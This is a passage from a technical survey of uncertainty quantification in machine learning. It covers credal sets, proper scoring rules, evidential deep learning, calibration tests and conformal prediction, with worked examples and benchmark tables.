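The epistemic measure is less new than it appears. With total variation distance, it is exactly half of maximum mean imprecision, as the paper itself proves, so the two rank any collection of credal sets identically. The paper criticises measures based on lower and upper probabilities because different credal sets can have the same bounds, but that criticism then applies equally to its own measure. What it does offer is a much faster calculation for ensembles, since comparing every pair of networks is enough. The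 paper reports these average times for the test sets of 64 datasets:

| Epistemic measure | Main cost | Up to 10 classes | More than 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy difference | A numerical search for each input | 9.3 seconds | 11.7 seconds |
| Generalised Hartley | Grows as 3^K for K classes | 8.7 seconds | No result |
| Half the largest distance | Comparing pairs of networks | 0.004 seconds | 0.018 seconds |

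Upper entropy is the slow part of computing the entropy difference. The lowest-entropy mixture of several networks' predictions is always one of the individual predictions, so it can be found by checking each one, but the highest-entropy mixture can be any combination of them.

The paper acknowledges that one badly calibrated network can distort its measures. If four networks assign probability 0.95 to the class "dog" and a fifth assigns it 0.2, total uncertainty is 0.8, even if the fifth network is faulty.

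### One dissenter in ten

The evenly split ensemble gave mutual information of 0.53. Suppose instead that nine of the ten networks give the class 0.9 and only one gives it 0.1. The average is now 0.82, with an entropy of 0.68, so mutual information falls to 0.21. The probability interval still runs from 0.1 to 0.9:

| Measure | Five and five | Nine and one |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.53 | 0.21 |
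| Label-wise variance | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Entropy difference | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Generalised Hartley, maximum mean imprecision | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The lower values are right if the fraction of networks making each prediction is informative. If the ten networks are draws from a posterior that the user trusts, the minority prediction has a probability of only 1/10, so learning the true distribution would change the forecast less on average than it would with an even split.

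The values should stay unchanged if the shares of networks making each prediction are accidental. Nine networks of the same design might make a mistake that a tenth, of another design, avoids. Training more networks of the first design would then lower mutual information without adding any evidence. A measure that ignores the shares also suits a system in which one missed danger does far more harm than many unnecessary referrals to a human.

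Users with labelled test data can check which case they are in. If predictions are wrong less often on inputs with one dissenter than on inputs with five, the shares carry information that the interval discards.

### What mutual information measures

Mutual information is the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty for Bayesian networks and ensembles, but Wimmer, Sale and colleagues found several incoherences in it (*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, 2022). They also question the use of average entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty, and the idea that the two measures should add up to total uncertainty.

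If a learner considers every bias of a coin from 0 to 1 equally probable, the mutual information is only about 0.28 bits. If a learner instead knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum. By this measure, the second learner appears to have much more epistemic uncertainty, even though they have ruled out almost every bias.

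Mutual information also lacks shift invariance. An ensemble split evenly between predictions of 0.4 and 0.6 scores 0.03, while one split evenly between 0 and 0.2 scores 0.11, although the predictions differ by 0.2 in both. Label-wise variance is 0.02 in both cases, so it avoids this problem, but it still has the first one, since it is 0.17 for the learner with a uniform distribution and 0.5 for the other learner.

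The first result is easier to defend if mutual information is treated as a measure of how much learning the true distribution would improve the forecast, on average, instead of how much the learner doesn't know. Looking at the coin with two identical sides settles every future toss, whereas a coin usually stays unpredictable even when its bias is known. Mutual information is therefore a sensible guide to which data to collect next but a poor measure of ignorance, and papers often use it for both.

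### Choosing a measure through a loss function

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, turn this interpretation into a general method. A scoring rule assigns a loss to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true distribution. The expected loss of any forecast is then the sum of the loss the true distribution would incur, which corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty, and the extra loss due to the forecast differing from the true distribution, which corresponds to epistemic uncertainty.

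With log loss, the first part is entropy, and the average extra loss of the ensemble's mean prediction is mutual information. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier allow other losses. They also compare random pairs of predictions, rather than each prediction with the mean, because the mean may not represent what the learner believes. For the Brier score, which is the sum of squared errors over the classes, the pairwise measure is just twice the label-wise variance.

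A credal set has no weights for an average, so its epistemic uncertainty is the largest extra loss for any pair of distributions in the set, one serving as the forecast and the other as the truth. Aleatoric uncertainty becomes a range. The choice of loss makes a large difference to the two intervals that had the same entropy difference:

| Loss | Just above 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Unlimited | Unlimited |
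| Brier score | 0.5 | 2 |
| Zero-one loss | 0 | 1 |

Log loss has no upper limit because a forecast may give probability 0 to an outcome that occurs. It therefore violates boundedness and cannot rank sets that include such a forecast. Zero-one loss depends only on whether the most probable class was correct. Every distribution in the first interval favours the same class, so it is clear which class to predict, although the outcome remains uncertain.

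The zero-one result holds only if all errors are equally bad. If missing a tumour is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should act when the probability of a tumour is above 1/11. An interval from 0.05 to 0.3 then leaves the decision open, but zero-one loss gives it an epistemic uncertainty of 0 because "no tumour" is always more probable. The loss therefore has to reflect how bad each error is. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, by the same three researchers, concludes that no single measure is best and that users should choose one to suit the application. The disagreements among the axioms seem to support this conclusion too, since most of the conflicts are between measures that answer different questions.

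### Whether there are only two kinds of uncertainty

Some researchers doubt that the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is well defined. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) describe the dispute in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*. Bickford Smith and colleagues argued in 2025 that the two terms have to cover at least four things: how uncertain a prediction is, how much more data would reduce that uncertainty, how well the model predicts, and how varied the outcomes are. Yusuf Sale and colleagues replied in 2026 that the terms are clear once one states what is allowed to change, such as the amount of data, the features or the type of model, and that the reported failures come from particular formulas rather than from the division itself.

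Alamri and colleagues agree that the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" make sense only relative to a stated resource, and tested this on an artificial two-class problem with known true probabilities. A neural network trained on few examples was overconfident. More data made it more uncertain while bringing its predictions closer to the truth, so calling epistemic uncertainty "reducible by data" can be misleading.

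Networks with only one or two hidden units had the opposite fault and were more uncertain than the true probabilities justified, even with 20,000 examples. More data didn't remove the excess uncertainty, so under the usual definitions it would count as aleatoric, but wider networks did remove it. Shaker and Hüllermeier count this kind of error as epistemic and call it model uncertainty. Disagreement within an ensemble of equally small networks could not reveal it, because all the members would have the same limitation.

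Alamri and colleagues propose deriving uncertainty measures from a model and a loss instead of debating definitions. They draw outcomes from the model's predictions and calculate the loss the true distribution would incur on them. For an ensemble, the expected loss has three parts: the disagreement between the networks, their average entropy, and a "grounding" term that measures the distance between the average prediction and the truth. With log loss, the first two are the familiar mutual information and average entropy.

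Only the grounding term compares the predictions with the true distribution, so calculating it requires knowing that distribution. Suppose an event has probability 0.7. Every member of one ensemble predicts 0.7, and every member of another predicts 0.3. Both ensembles have an entropy of 0.88 and no disagreement, so every measure that uses only the predictions gives them the same score, even though the first is correct and the second favours the less likely outcome.

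## Training and testing epistemic uncertainty against data

Most datasets contain one label for each input. A photograph from the wildlife camera has the label "wolf", not a 0.7 probability of showing a wolf, so nobody can directly compare a prediction with the true distribution.

Proper scoring rules solve this problem for a single predicted distribution, because no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true distribution. A rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected loss. If the true probability of a wolf is 0.7, the expected Brier score is 0.42 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.50 for a forecast of 0.9. A network that minimises this score over many similar photographs therefore moves towards 0.7, even though no single label contains that number.

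A second-order distribution or a credal set also describes how uncertain the model's estimate of the probability is. Training could make this description accurate if some loss rewarded accuracy in the same way.

### Why single labels cannot reward honesty

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) studied whether a loss for second-order distributions can reward honesty. They assume that the loss L depends only on the reported second-order distribution R and the observed label y. The learner's belief Q is a second-order distribution over the possible true distributions. The loss rewards honesty if reporting Q minimizes the learner's expected loss.

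To find the expected loss of a report, the learner averages over the distributions it considers possible, and then over the labels that each would produce. Together, the two averages give each label its mean probability under Q, so the expected loss is

Σ (mean probability of y under Q) × L(R, y),

where the sum runs over the labels. The belief Q affects this sum only through its mean. Suppose one learner knows that a coin is fair and another considers every bias equally probable. Both expect heads with probability 1/2, so both calculate the same expected loss for every possible report. A report that is best for one is also best for the other, and no loss can make honesty the only best choice for both.

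Bengs and colleagues state one part of their theorem too strongly. They claim that a continuous loss cannot be proper if it falls exactly when the mean probability of the observed label rises. With two classes, the Brier score of the mean prediction is a counterexample, because it meets this condition and an honest report minimises it. But every other report with the same mean does equally well, so a strictly proper loss remains impossible.

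The argument depends on having one label per input. If each coin is tossed twice, the first learner expects two heads with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 1/3, so a loss based on pairs could distinguish them. Bengs and colleagues consider and reject learning from samples of the true distribution itself, because each input has only one. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and needs a prior, which influences the result.

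Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles avoid the problem because they don't train the spread of their predictions directly. Each network in an ensemble minimises an ordinary loss, and the spread comes from random initialisation, which doesn't guarantee that the spread is correct.

### Evidential deep learning

The impossibility result applies most directly to evidential deep learning, in which a single network outputs a second-order distribution. For classification, this is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which the network specifies by one count per class, like the real and imaginary draws in the imprecise Dirichlet model (IDM). Counts of 8 and 2 give the first class the same mean probability, 0.8, as counts of 80 and 20, but with the weight of ten observations instead of a hundred. The method is popular because it needs only one network and no prior over the network's parameters.

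Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, divide the losses used for this into two types. One type scores the mean prediction. The other scores every distribution that the network considers possible and averages the scores. If the true probability of the first class is 0.8, the expected log losses (with natural logarithms) are:

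| Counts | Score of the mean | Mean of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 0.500 | 0.555 |
| 80 and 20 | 0.500 | 0.505 |
| 800 and 200 | 0.500 | 0.501 |

The first loss doesn't determine the size of the counts, so the reported epistemic uncertainty is arbitrary. The second loss keeps falling as the counts grow, so minimizing it pushes the reported epistemic uncertainty toward zero, however little data there is. Jürgens and colleagues proved that this happens with any convex loss if the network is flexible enough.

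Most evidential methods therefore add a penalty for confident outputs. Jürgens and colleagues showed that a common form of this penalty fixes the total epistemic uncertainty over the training inputs at a level that depends on the penalty weight the user chooses.

Testing the methods required a standard for the right amount of uncertainty. The standard was how much an ordinary network's predictions vary when the network is retrained on new training sets of the same size. This can be measured only in simulations, which can generate as many new training sets as needed. The simulation had two classes and one feature, and the true probability of one class ranged from 0.5 to 0.9 over the training inputs. The standard was estimated from 100 training sets.

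Without a penalty, the second type of loss gave almost no spread, and the counts were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. The first type gave very different spreads when training was repeated on the same data. A penalty made the results more stable, but the spread still differed clearly from the standard, especially where there were no training data. None of the six penalty weights tested, from 0 to 0.5, fixed this. The simulations matter because the corresponding theorem shows only that some penalty weight gives the wrong spread for some input, not that every weight does.

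One defence of evidential methods is that many applications only need to rank inputs by uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that this explains the good results reported for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and that the scores may measure how common similar inputs were in the training data. However, two evidential methods did worse than an ordinary network on ImageNet in the *probly* benchmark of November 2026, so even the ranking is in doubt.

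### Scoring a set of probabilities

Credal sets pose a further problem because they don't assign weights to their members. A forecaster with a set of beliefs therefore has no single expected loss to minimise and needs a decision rule to compare possible reports. A forecaster who believes that the probability of rain is between 0.4 and 0.6, and wants to minimise the worst-case expected Brier score, will report 0.5. That forecast has an expected loss of 0.50 whatever the probability of rain, while a forecast of 0.6 could have an expected loss as high as 0.56. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather, and has an interval from 0 to 1, will also report 0.5 under this rule.

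In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2012), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that no real-valued score for lower and upper probabilities is strictly proper. They instead used a score with several parts in order of priority, so that a later part can break a tie in an earlier one. This score gives an incentive to report honestly to forecasters who use gamma-maximin, or who apply E-admissibility first and then gamma-maximin.

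Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, judge an imprecise forecast relative to a particular decision problem and a particular set of distributions that might produce the data, rather than using one score for every purpose. They also find that proper scoring and calibration favour the same forecasts when probabilities are precise but can favour different ones when probabilities are imprecise.

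In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) replace the fixed score with a randomised one. The decision-maker first tells the forecaster which rules might be used to turn the reported set into a single distribution, and the score then depends on a random choice among them. For example, the decision-maker might use either the lower or the upper end of an interval. If the forecaster also adopts the chosen rule, someone whose interval for rain is 0.2 to 0.5 does best to report both ends honestly, because either may count.

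Lopes de Souza and colleagues mention training credal models as a possible use of proper scores for sets. But a score that encourages people to report their existing set of beliefs honestly doesn't necessarily produce a suitable set from data. In the example with two ends, an ordinary scoring rule would train both ends of the interval on the same labels. If it rained on 30% of similar days, both would move to 0.3 and the interval would shrink to a single point, much as the intervals of credal deep ensembles nearly collapsed in practice.

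### The error that ensembles share

In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue that current methods of estimating epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete because they leave out some errors. They divide a model's expected loss into the randomness of the outcome, the variance of the predictions and their bias. Variance is how much the predictions change with new training data or a new random start. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the predictions over these changes. Both are epistemic because better data or a better model could reduce them.

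Second-order methods measure only variance, since measuring bias requires the true distribution. Even very flexible networks are biased, because training on limited data requires regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions. Most methods also capture only part of the variance. For example, the members of an ordinary deep ensemble start from different random weights but train on the same data, so their disagreement doesn't measure how much the predictions would change with other data.

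Bias also inflates estimates of aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a network predicts both a value and the variance of the noise around it. If there is no noise but the prediction is always 0.5 too low, the network learns a noise variance of 0.25.

Jiménez and colleagues show this with artificial data. For low inputs, the true curve changes rapidly and has almost no noise, so most of the uncertainty should be epistemic. A deep ensemble failed to learn the curve there, but its members made similar errors, so it reported high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty. A user who relied on these estimates might decide not to collect more data where it would help most. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that such estimates are suitable for high-stakes decisions only if users fully understand these limits.

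Their examples concern second-order distributions, but a credal wrapper has the same fault, as in the example of the dog in snow. A credal set could in principle be wide enough to allow for bias, if its designer had a way to know how wide it should be.

### Calibration tests

Labels can show that a model is wrong when inputs are examined in groups. If a classifier is calibrated, 70% of the photographs to which it gives a 0.7 probability of a wolf do show wolves. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (Jürgens, Mortier et al., 2025) extends this idea to credal sets by searching for a calibrated mixture of the set's members. The mixture weights can vary from input to input because different networks may be reliable in different regions of the input space.

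If a credal set always contains the true distribution, some mixture of its members is calibrated, so failing the test is evidence that the set sometimes misses the truth. Passing is much less informative. If half of all photographs show wolves, predicting 0.5 for each one is calibrated, so any set that always contains 0.5 can pass, including the vacuous set. The test can reject sets that are too narrow, but rejecting those that are too wide requires a separate measure of size.

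In *Can We Trust Our Models?* (June 2026), Hoarau proposed a condition called epistemic calibration for second-order predictions with two classes. Inputs are grouped together only if they receive the same second-order distribution, not just the same mean. Within each group, the observed frequency of a class must equal its mean predicted probability. Hoarau proved that this is equivalent to requiring the variance of the individual predictions to equal their average squared distance from the observed frequency.

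In the second version, the average squared distance always equals the variance plus the squared error of the mean, so the two sides match whenever the mean is right, whatever the spread. If a class occurs in 70% of the cases in a group, an ensemble meets the condition when all its members predict 0.7, and also when half predict 0.5 and half predict 0.9. Epistemic calibration is therefore a stricter test of the mean and doesn't test whether the spread has the right size.

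Hoarau also proved that when a model is epistemically calibrated, its spread contains no information about the label beyond what the mean gives. Abstaining when the spread is large would then catch no errors that a threshold on the mean would miss. The spread can help with abstention only when the class occurs at different rates among inputs with the same mean but different spreads. This can happen even if the mean is calibrated. Suppose the mean is 0.7 for every input and the class occurs in 70% of cases overall, but in 90% of those with a small spread and 50% of those with a large one. Abstaining when the spread is large would remove the least reliable predictions, which a threshold on the mean cannot separate from the rest. The naive credal classifier similarly flagged unreliable answers that naive Bayes gave with high confidence.

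Few inputs receive exactly the same set of predictions, so Hoarau groups similar ones. The number of possible groups can grow exponentially with the number of networks. On simple artificial data, Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated in this sense. On two-class tasks made from CIFAR10, it beat only random forests among the methods designed to produce a second-order distribution, because it can separate classes only with a linear boundary. The two best of these methods make repeated predictions with random parts of a network switched off.

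Hoarau presents this work as complementary to that of Jiménez and colleagues, who argue that bias makes a complete estimate of epistemic uncertainty impossible. He argues that a model can still be trusted locally if it passes his test. This answers them only partly, because the test uses the average frequency in a group. If the true probability is 0.9 for half of a group and 0.5 for the other half, a prediction of 0.7 passes, although it is wrong by 0.2 for every input.

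### Coverage of annotators' votes

Researchers can test credal sets more directly with first-order data, in which each input comes with a distribution over labels, usually taken from the votes of many annotators. Coverage is the share of inputs for which the credal set contains that distribution. Efficiency is one minus the average width of the class intervals, so a single distribution has an efficiency of 1 and a vacuous set has an efficiency of 0. Unlike a measure of ensemble disagreement, coverage is sensitive to bias.

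*Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* used this test on photographs, MRI scans and pairs of sentences with 100 annotations each. The relative likelihood method could reach high coverage by changing its threshold, but credal ensembling stayed at low coverage on the sentences and scans. According to the paper, the two measures are not well defined for Bayesian methods, because a second-order distribution has no fixed boundary between what it includes and excludes.

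Hofman and colleagues applied the test to three other combinations of data and networks in the *probly* benchmark, with ten networks per method:

| Images | Method | Coverage by mixtures | Coverage by intervals | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse bone, 3 classes | Credal ensembling | 3.1% | 3.6% | 0.12 |
| | Relative likelihood | 3.5% | 4.5% | 0.16 |
| | Credal wrapper | 2.3% | 2.9% | 0.14 |
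| MRI quality, 2 classes | Credal ensembling | 26.7% | 26.7% | 0.13 |
| | Relative likelihood | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0.67 |
| | Credal wrapper | 23.3% | 23.3% | 0.13 |
| Artificial, 6 classes | Credal ensembling | 23.0% | 30.5% | 0.12 |
| | Relative likelihood | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.09 |
| | Credal wrapper | 21.3% | 29.6% | 0.12 |

On the bone images, all three methods missed the annotators' distribution at least 95% of the time. For at least one class, the networks' average prediction differed from the annotators' share by about 0.22 to 0.24 on average, more than the average width of the intervals. The networks' predictions were much closer to each other than to the annotators' distribution.

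The high coverage of relative likelihood on the MRI images is less impressive given that its intervals covered two-thirds of the possible range. If the annotators' shares were spread evenly from 0 to 1, one interval of that width, used for every image, would cover 67% of them. The dataset also has only 310 images, and Hofman and colleagues held out a fifth of them for testing, so the difference between 23.3% and 26.7% amounts to about two images.

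The same method had the widest intervals on the MRI images and the narrowest on the artificial images, where its average prediction was also the least accurate of the three. This supports the objection that the width of these sets is not necessarily related to the model's error.

The test is limited because a small number of annotators' votes gives only a rough estimate of the true distribution. If each annotator chooses a class with probability 0.7, exactly seven out of ten will choose it only 27% of the time. A correct interval from 0.65 to 0.75 would therefore appear to miss the truth in 73% of cases. With 100 votes, it would appear to miss in about 23%. Some of the failures on the bone images may come from this sampling variation, although it would affect all three methods.

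The votes may also reflect the annotators more than the images. Radiologists might disagree about a scan because it is blurred or because some of them are less experienced, even though the patient either has a tumour or doesn't. Hofman and colleagues set this problem aside by treating annotation as part of the process the model has to predict. A set that passes their test contains the distribution of opinions about the scan but may still exclude the correct diagnosis.

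## Conformal prediction as imprecise probability

Credal sets from neural networks come with no guarantee that they contain the true distribution. Conformal prediction does offer a guarantee, but usually for a set of labels. Vovk and colleagues set out the method in a 2005 book. Statisticians later found that its output also defines a credal set, and more recent methods use conformal prediction to build credal sets that cover the label distribution.

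### From scores to a set of labels

Conformal prediction starts with a trained classifier and calibration data, which are labelled examples not used to train the classifier. It also needs a nonconformity score, which measures how poorly a label fits a given input. A common score is one minus the probability that the classifier assigns to the label.

Suppose the wildlife camera has nine calibration photographs, and the scores of their correct labels are 0.05, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. The classifier then gives a new photograph the probabilities 0.70 for dog, 0.25 for wolf and 0.05 for fox. Each label receives a p-value that depends on how its score ranks among the calibration scores:

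p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration scores).

| Label | Score | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.30 | 7 | 0.8 |
| Wolf | 0.75 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Fox | 0.95 | 0 | 0.1 |

The predicted set contains every label whose p-value is above a chosen error rate α. With α = 0.5 it contains only dog, and with α = 0.2 it contains dog and wolf. With nine calibration scores, no p-value can be below 0.1, so for any α below 0.1 the set contains all three labels.

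This is the split version of the method. The original version, called full conformal prediction, needs no separate calibration data. It adds the new input to the data with each candidate label in turn and measures how unusual each example is compared with the others. This usually takes much more computation than the split version.

### Why the guarantee holds only on average

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the nine calibration examples and the new one is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. Under exchangeability, the score of the new photograph's correct label is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. Its p-value is 0.2 or lower only if the score is one of the two highest, which happens with probability 2/10. The set for α = 0.2 therefore misses the correct label at most 20% of the time. Ties between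 scores can only raise the p-values and make misses rarer.

This argument works for any classifier and any score, but a poor classifier produces larger sets. It fails if the classifier was trained on the calibration photographs, because their scores would then be lower than those of new photographs. It also fails if the new photographs come from a different distribution.

The 80% is an average over calibration samples and new photographs. If 90% of the photographs are taken by day and 10% at night, the sets might contain the correct label for 85% of the day photographs and only 35% of the night ones, which averages 80%. Night photographs tend to have higher scores, so once we know that a photograph was taken at night, its ten possible ranks are no longer equally probable.

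Calibrating on night photographs alone would give a guarantee for night photographs. This approach doesn't extend to individual inputs, because a blurred photograph of a particular animal may have no close match in the calibration data. Lei and Wasserman proved in 2013 that, without further assumptions, no finite sample can give a useful guarantee for every input.

### P-values as degrees of possibility

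The p-values are not class probabilities, and in the example they add up to 1.3. Cella and Martin (2020), in *Strong validity, consonance, and conformal prediction*, treat them as degrees of possibility, so an event is as plausible as its most plausible label. This reading requires the largest value to be 1, so suppose for now that the values are 1 for dog, 0.4 for wolf and 0.1 for fox.

The upper probability of "wolf or fox" is 0.4, the larger of 0.4 and 0.1. The lower probability of dog is one minus this, or 0.6. The intervals are 0.6 to 1 for dog, 0 to 0.4 for wolf and 0 to 0.1 for fox.

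The credal set contains every distribution that gives each event at most its upper probability. Here, fox has a probability of at most 0.1, and wolf and fox together have at most 0.4. With the classes in the order dog, wolf, fox, these limits define a four-sided region with corners (1, 0, 0), (0.9, 0, 0.1), (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

Cella and Martin proved that these upper probabilities have a property they call strong validity. For any event, the probability that the event happens and its upper probability is at most α is no more than α. If the event happens, it contains the correct label, so its upper probability is at least that label's p-value. So if the upper probability is at most α, the p-value is too, and this happens with probability at most α.

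The same argument applies to events that the user chooses after seeing the p-values, which is not true of an ordinary probability distribution. If a classifier gives each of 20 labels a probability of 0.05, an event with probability 0.05 always occurs, whichever label is correct. With possibility values, the correct label falls in some event with an upper probability of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, however many events one considers.

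Strong validity is a guarantee over all cases, so an event can still happen in more than 10% of the cases where its upper probability is 0.1. For example, if fox has an upper probability of 0.1 or less in only 20% of photographs, fox can be the correct label in half of those without violating the guarantee, since that is 10% of all photographs.

Cella and Martin also argue that no single predictive distribution can be strongly valid unless it uses the unknown true distribution, but they haven't found a rigorous proof. They support their case for imprecision with a simulation of a flexible Bayesian model. Its 90% prediction intervals contained the next value only 73% of the time after 20 observations from a distribution with very heavy tails, and 85% after 40. With normal data, the figures were 88% and 92%. The simulation used one prior, so it shows that such failures are possible but not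 how common they are.

### Conformal sets as highest density regions

An imprecise highest density region is the smallest set of labels whose lower probability is at least 1 − α. *Conformal Prediction Regions Are Imprecise Highest Density Regions* (Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) proves that this region is the conformal set when the credal set is defined by full conformal p-values.

For a finite number of labels, the result follows from the definitions. The lower probability of a set of labels is one minus the largest p-value outside it. This is at least 1 − α exactly when every label outside the set has a p-value of at most α. The smallest such set therefore contains exactly the labels with p-values above α. In the example, the lower probability is 0.6 for "dog" and 0.9 for "dog or wolf". With α = 0.2, the required level is 0.8, so the region contains dog and wolf, the same as the conformal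 set.

Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier define the region by a lower probability of exactly 1 − α, but no set in this example has a lower probability of exactly 0.8. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by requiring at least 1 − α, and proves the result for split conformal prediction. *A Category-Theoretic Analysis of Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a version with a larger credal set, whose upper bounds apply only to closed sets of outcomes. This version requires a continuous score and a compact range of outcomes, which for numbers means closed and bounded.

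### When no label has the value 1

All these results require the largest p-value to be 1. In the original example, the largest was 0.8, for dog. The upper probability of the three labels together would then be 0.8, but every distribution gives them a total probability of 1, so the credal set would be empty.

One common repair divides every p-value by the largest, which gives 1, 0.5 and 0.125. The other raises only the largest to 1, which gives 1, 0.4 and 0.1. Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier prefer the second because it leads to smaller sets. Neither repair lowers any p-value, so the conformal sets never shrink and keep their guarantee.

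The second repair can hide a warning. Suppose a very accurate classifier has calibration scores that are all below 0.5, and a strange photograph receives almost equal probabilities for dog, wolf and fox. All three labels have scores of about 0.67 and p-values of 0.1, so the conformal set for α = 0.1 is empty, a sign that no label fits. The repair raises one of the p-values to 1 and leaves the other two at 0.1, which gives the raised label a lower probability of 0.9 and makes the most uncertain photograph look like one of the clearest. Chau and colleagues acknowledge that the repair removes such warnings and suggest reporting the original largest p-value separately.

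### What the credal reading adds

The credal set gives bounds for every event, so a user can ask about "wolf or fox" without calibrating again. The user can also apply decision rules for credal sets, although the conformal guarantee doesn't extend to their results. In the example, dog has a probability of at least 0.6 and wolf at most 0.4, so dog dominates wolf and maximality returns only dog. But the conformal set with 80% coverage (α = 0.2) also includes wolf.

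This reading doesn't make the conformal sets smaller or strengthen their coverage. It also doesn't guarantee that the credal set contains the true distribution. Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier conclude that it does, but they treat a guarantee that holds on average over datasets as if it held for the credal set from a single dataset. The guarantee holds whatever the true distribution is, so by their reasoning the set would contain every distribution. The set in the example excludes many, including an even split between dog and wolf.

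This difference between averages and single datasets may also help explain a puzzle they raise. Conformal prediction can learn from data even though it assumes almost nothing about the data, much like a vacuous set of priors, which ordinary updating would leave vacuous. They conjecture that it can learn because it satisfies a weaker form of coherence than the classical theory of imprecise probability requires.

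### Scoring uncertainty by the shape of the set

Researchers often measure conformal uncertainty by the number of labels in the predicted set, which ignores most of the information in the p-values. With α = 0.1, the values (1, 0.4, 0.1) and (1, 0.15, 0.1) both give a set of two labels, although wolf, the middle label, is much less plausible in the second case.

Chau and colleagues instead apply measures of credal uncertainty to the whole set. Maximum mean imprecision, the largest gap between an event's upper and lower probabilities, equals the second-largest p-value, which is 0.4 in the first case and 0.15 in the second. The generalised Hartley measure is the average of log₂ of the number of labels in the predicted set, taken over all values of α from 0 to 1. In the first case, the set has one label over 0.6 of that range, two over 0.3 and three over 0.1, so the measure is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 ×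 1.58 = 0.46. In the second case it is 0.21. Because the conformal sets are nested, the measure can be calculated quickly by sorting the p-values, even with many classes.

They tested these scores by selective prediction on four collections of photographs. The figures are average accuracy in percent on the answered cases, as the share of refused cases rises from 0 to 90%:

| Uncertainty score | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
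|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised Hartley | 87.3 | 97.8 | 85.1 | 88.1 |
| Second-largest p-value | 86.3 | 97.7 | 83.5 | 86.2 |
| Number of labels, best of three α | 86.1 | 96.0 | 84.3 | 87.1 |
| Entropy of the classifier's probabilities | 87.3 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| One minus the highest probability | 87.3 | 96.7 | 85.3 | 86.9 |

The generalised Hartley measure beat set size, the number of labels in the prediction set, by 0.9 to 1.9 percentage points on every collection. In a test on distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from the CIFAR-10 images that the network knew, the Hartley measure had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.828 for the best set size. With α = 0.1, set size had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 because every input received a set of the same size.

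The comparison with the classifier's own probabilities is less clear. The generalised Hartley measure was more than a point better than any probability score on ImageNetV2, but it was level with entropy on CIFAR-100 and slightly behind the highest probability on Tiny ImageNet. These tests used one minus the predicted probability as the nonconformity score, so the same function turns probabilities into p-values for every input, and the p-values add no information about an input beyond the probabilities. Any gain comes from how the measure weights the competing classes. With three other nonconformity scores, one minus the highest probability beat all five credal measures tested in every selective prediction setting.

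Chau and colleagues describe their scores as measures of total uncertainty. If the correct label is partly random, the second-largest p-value can stay well above 0 even with a perfect classifier and unlimited calibration data. With n calibration examples, it is always at least 1/(n + 1), even when the input is clear.

They also proved that the approach fails for common forms of conformal regression, where the outcome is a number. For every input, each available p-value belongs to some possible outcome. An uncertainty score that uses only the p-values, and ignores where the outcomes lie, therefore gives every input the same value, even when the prediction intervals differ in width.

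### Sets that cover the label distribution

A credal set from p-values always contains a distribution that gives one label probability 1, so its lower entropy is always 0. In *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024) criticise such sets as notably conservative and instead make the whole label distribution the prediction target. This requires first-order data for calibration, but the classifier can train on ordinary labels.

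The score is now the total variation distance between the predicted distribution and the annotators' distribution. Suppose the distances for nine calibration photographs are 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.35. By the same ranking argument as before, the distance for a new photograph has at least an 80% probability of being no more than 0.20, the eighth smallest. The credal set therefore contains every distribution within 0.20 of the prediction. For a prediction of (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), the probability of dog ranges from 0.5 to 0.9, wolf from 0.05 to 0.45 and fox from 0 to 0.25.

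The width of this set depends on the classifier's measured errors, whereas the width of the credal wrapper depends on disagreement between networks. If all the networks share a mistake that also affects the calibration photographs, the distances will be large and the set will widen. But the guarantee again holds only on average. The same radius of 0.20 applies to every photograph, so it may be too large for clear photographs and too small for ambiguous ones.

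To make the width depend on the input, Javanmardi and colleagues also train a network to predict a Dirichlet distribution over label distributions. The credal set then contains the distributions with the highest density under this prediction, and the calibration data determine the cutoff. Bengs and colleagues' theorem on single labels doesn't rule out this training, because each training example comes with a label distribution rather than a single label.

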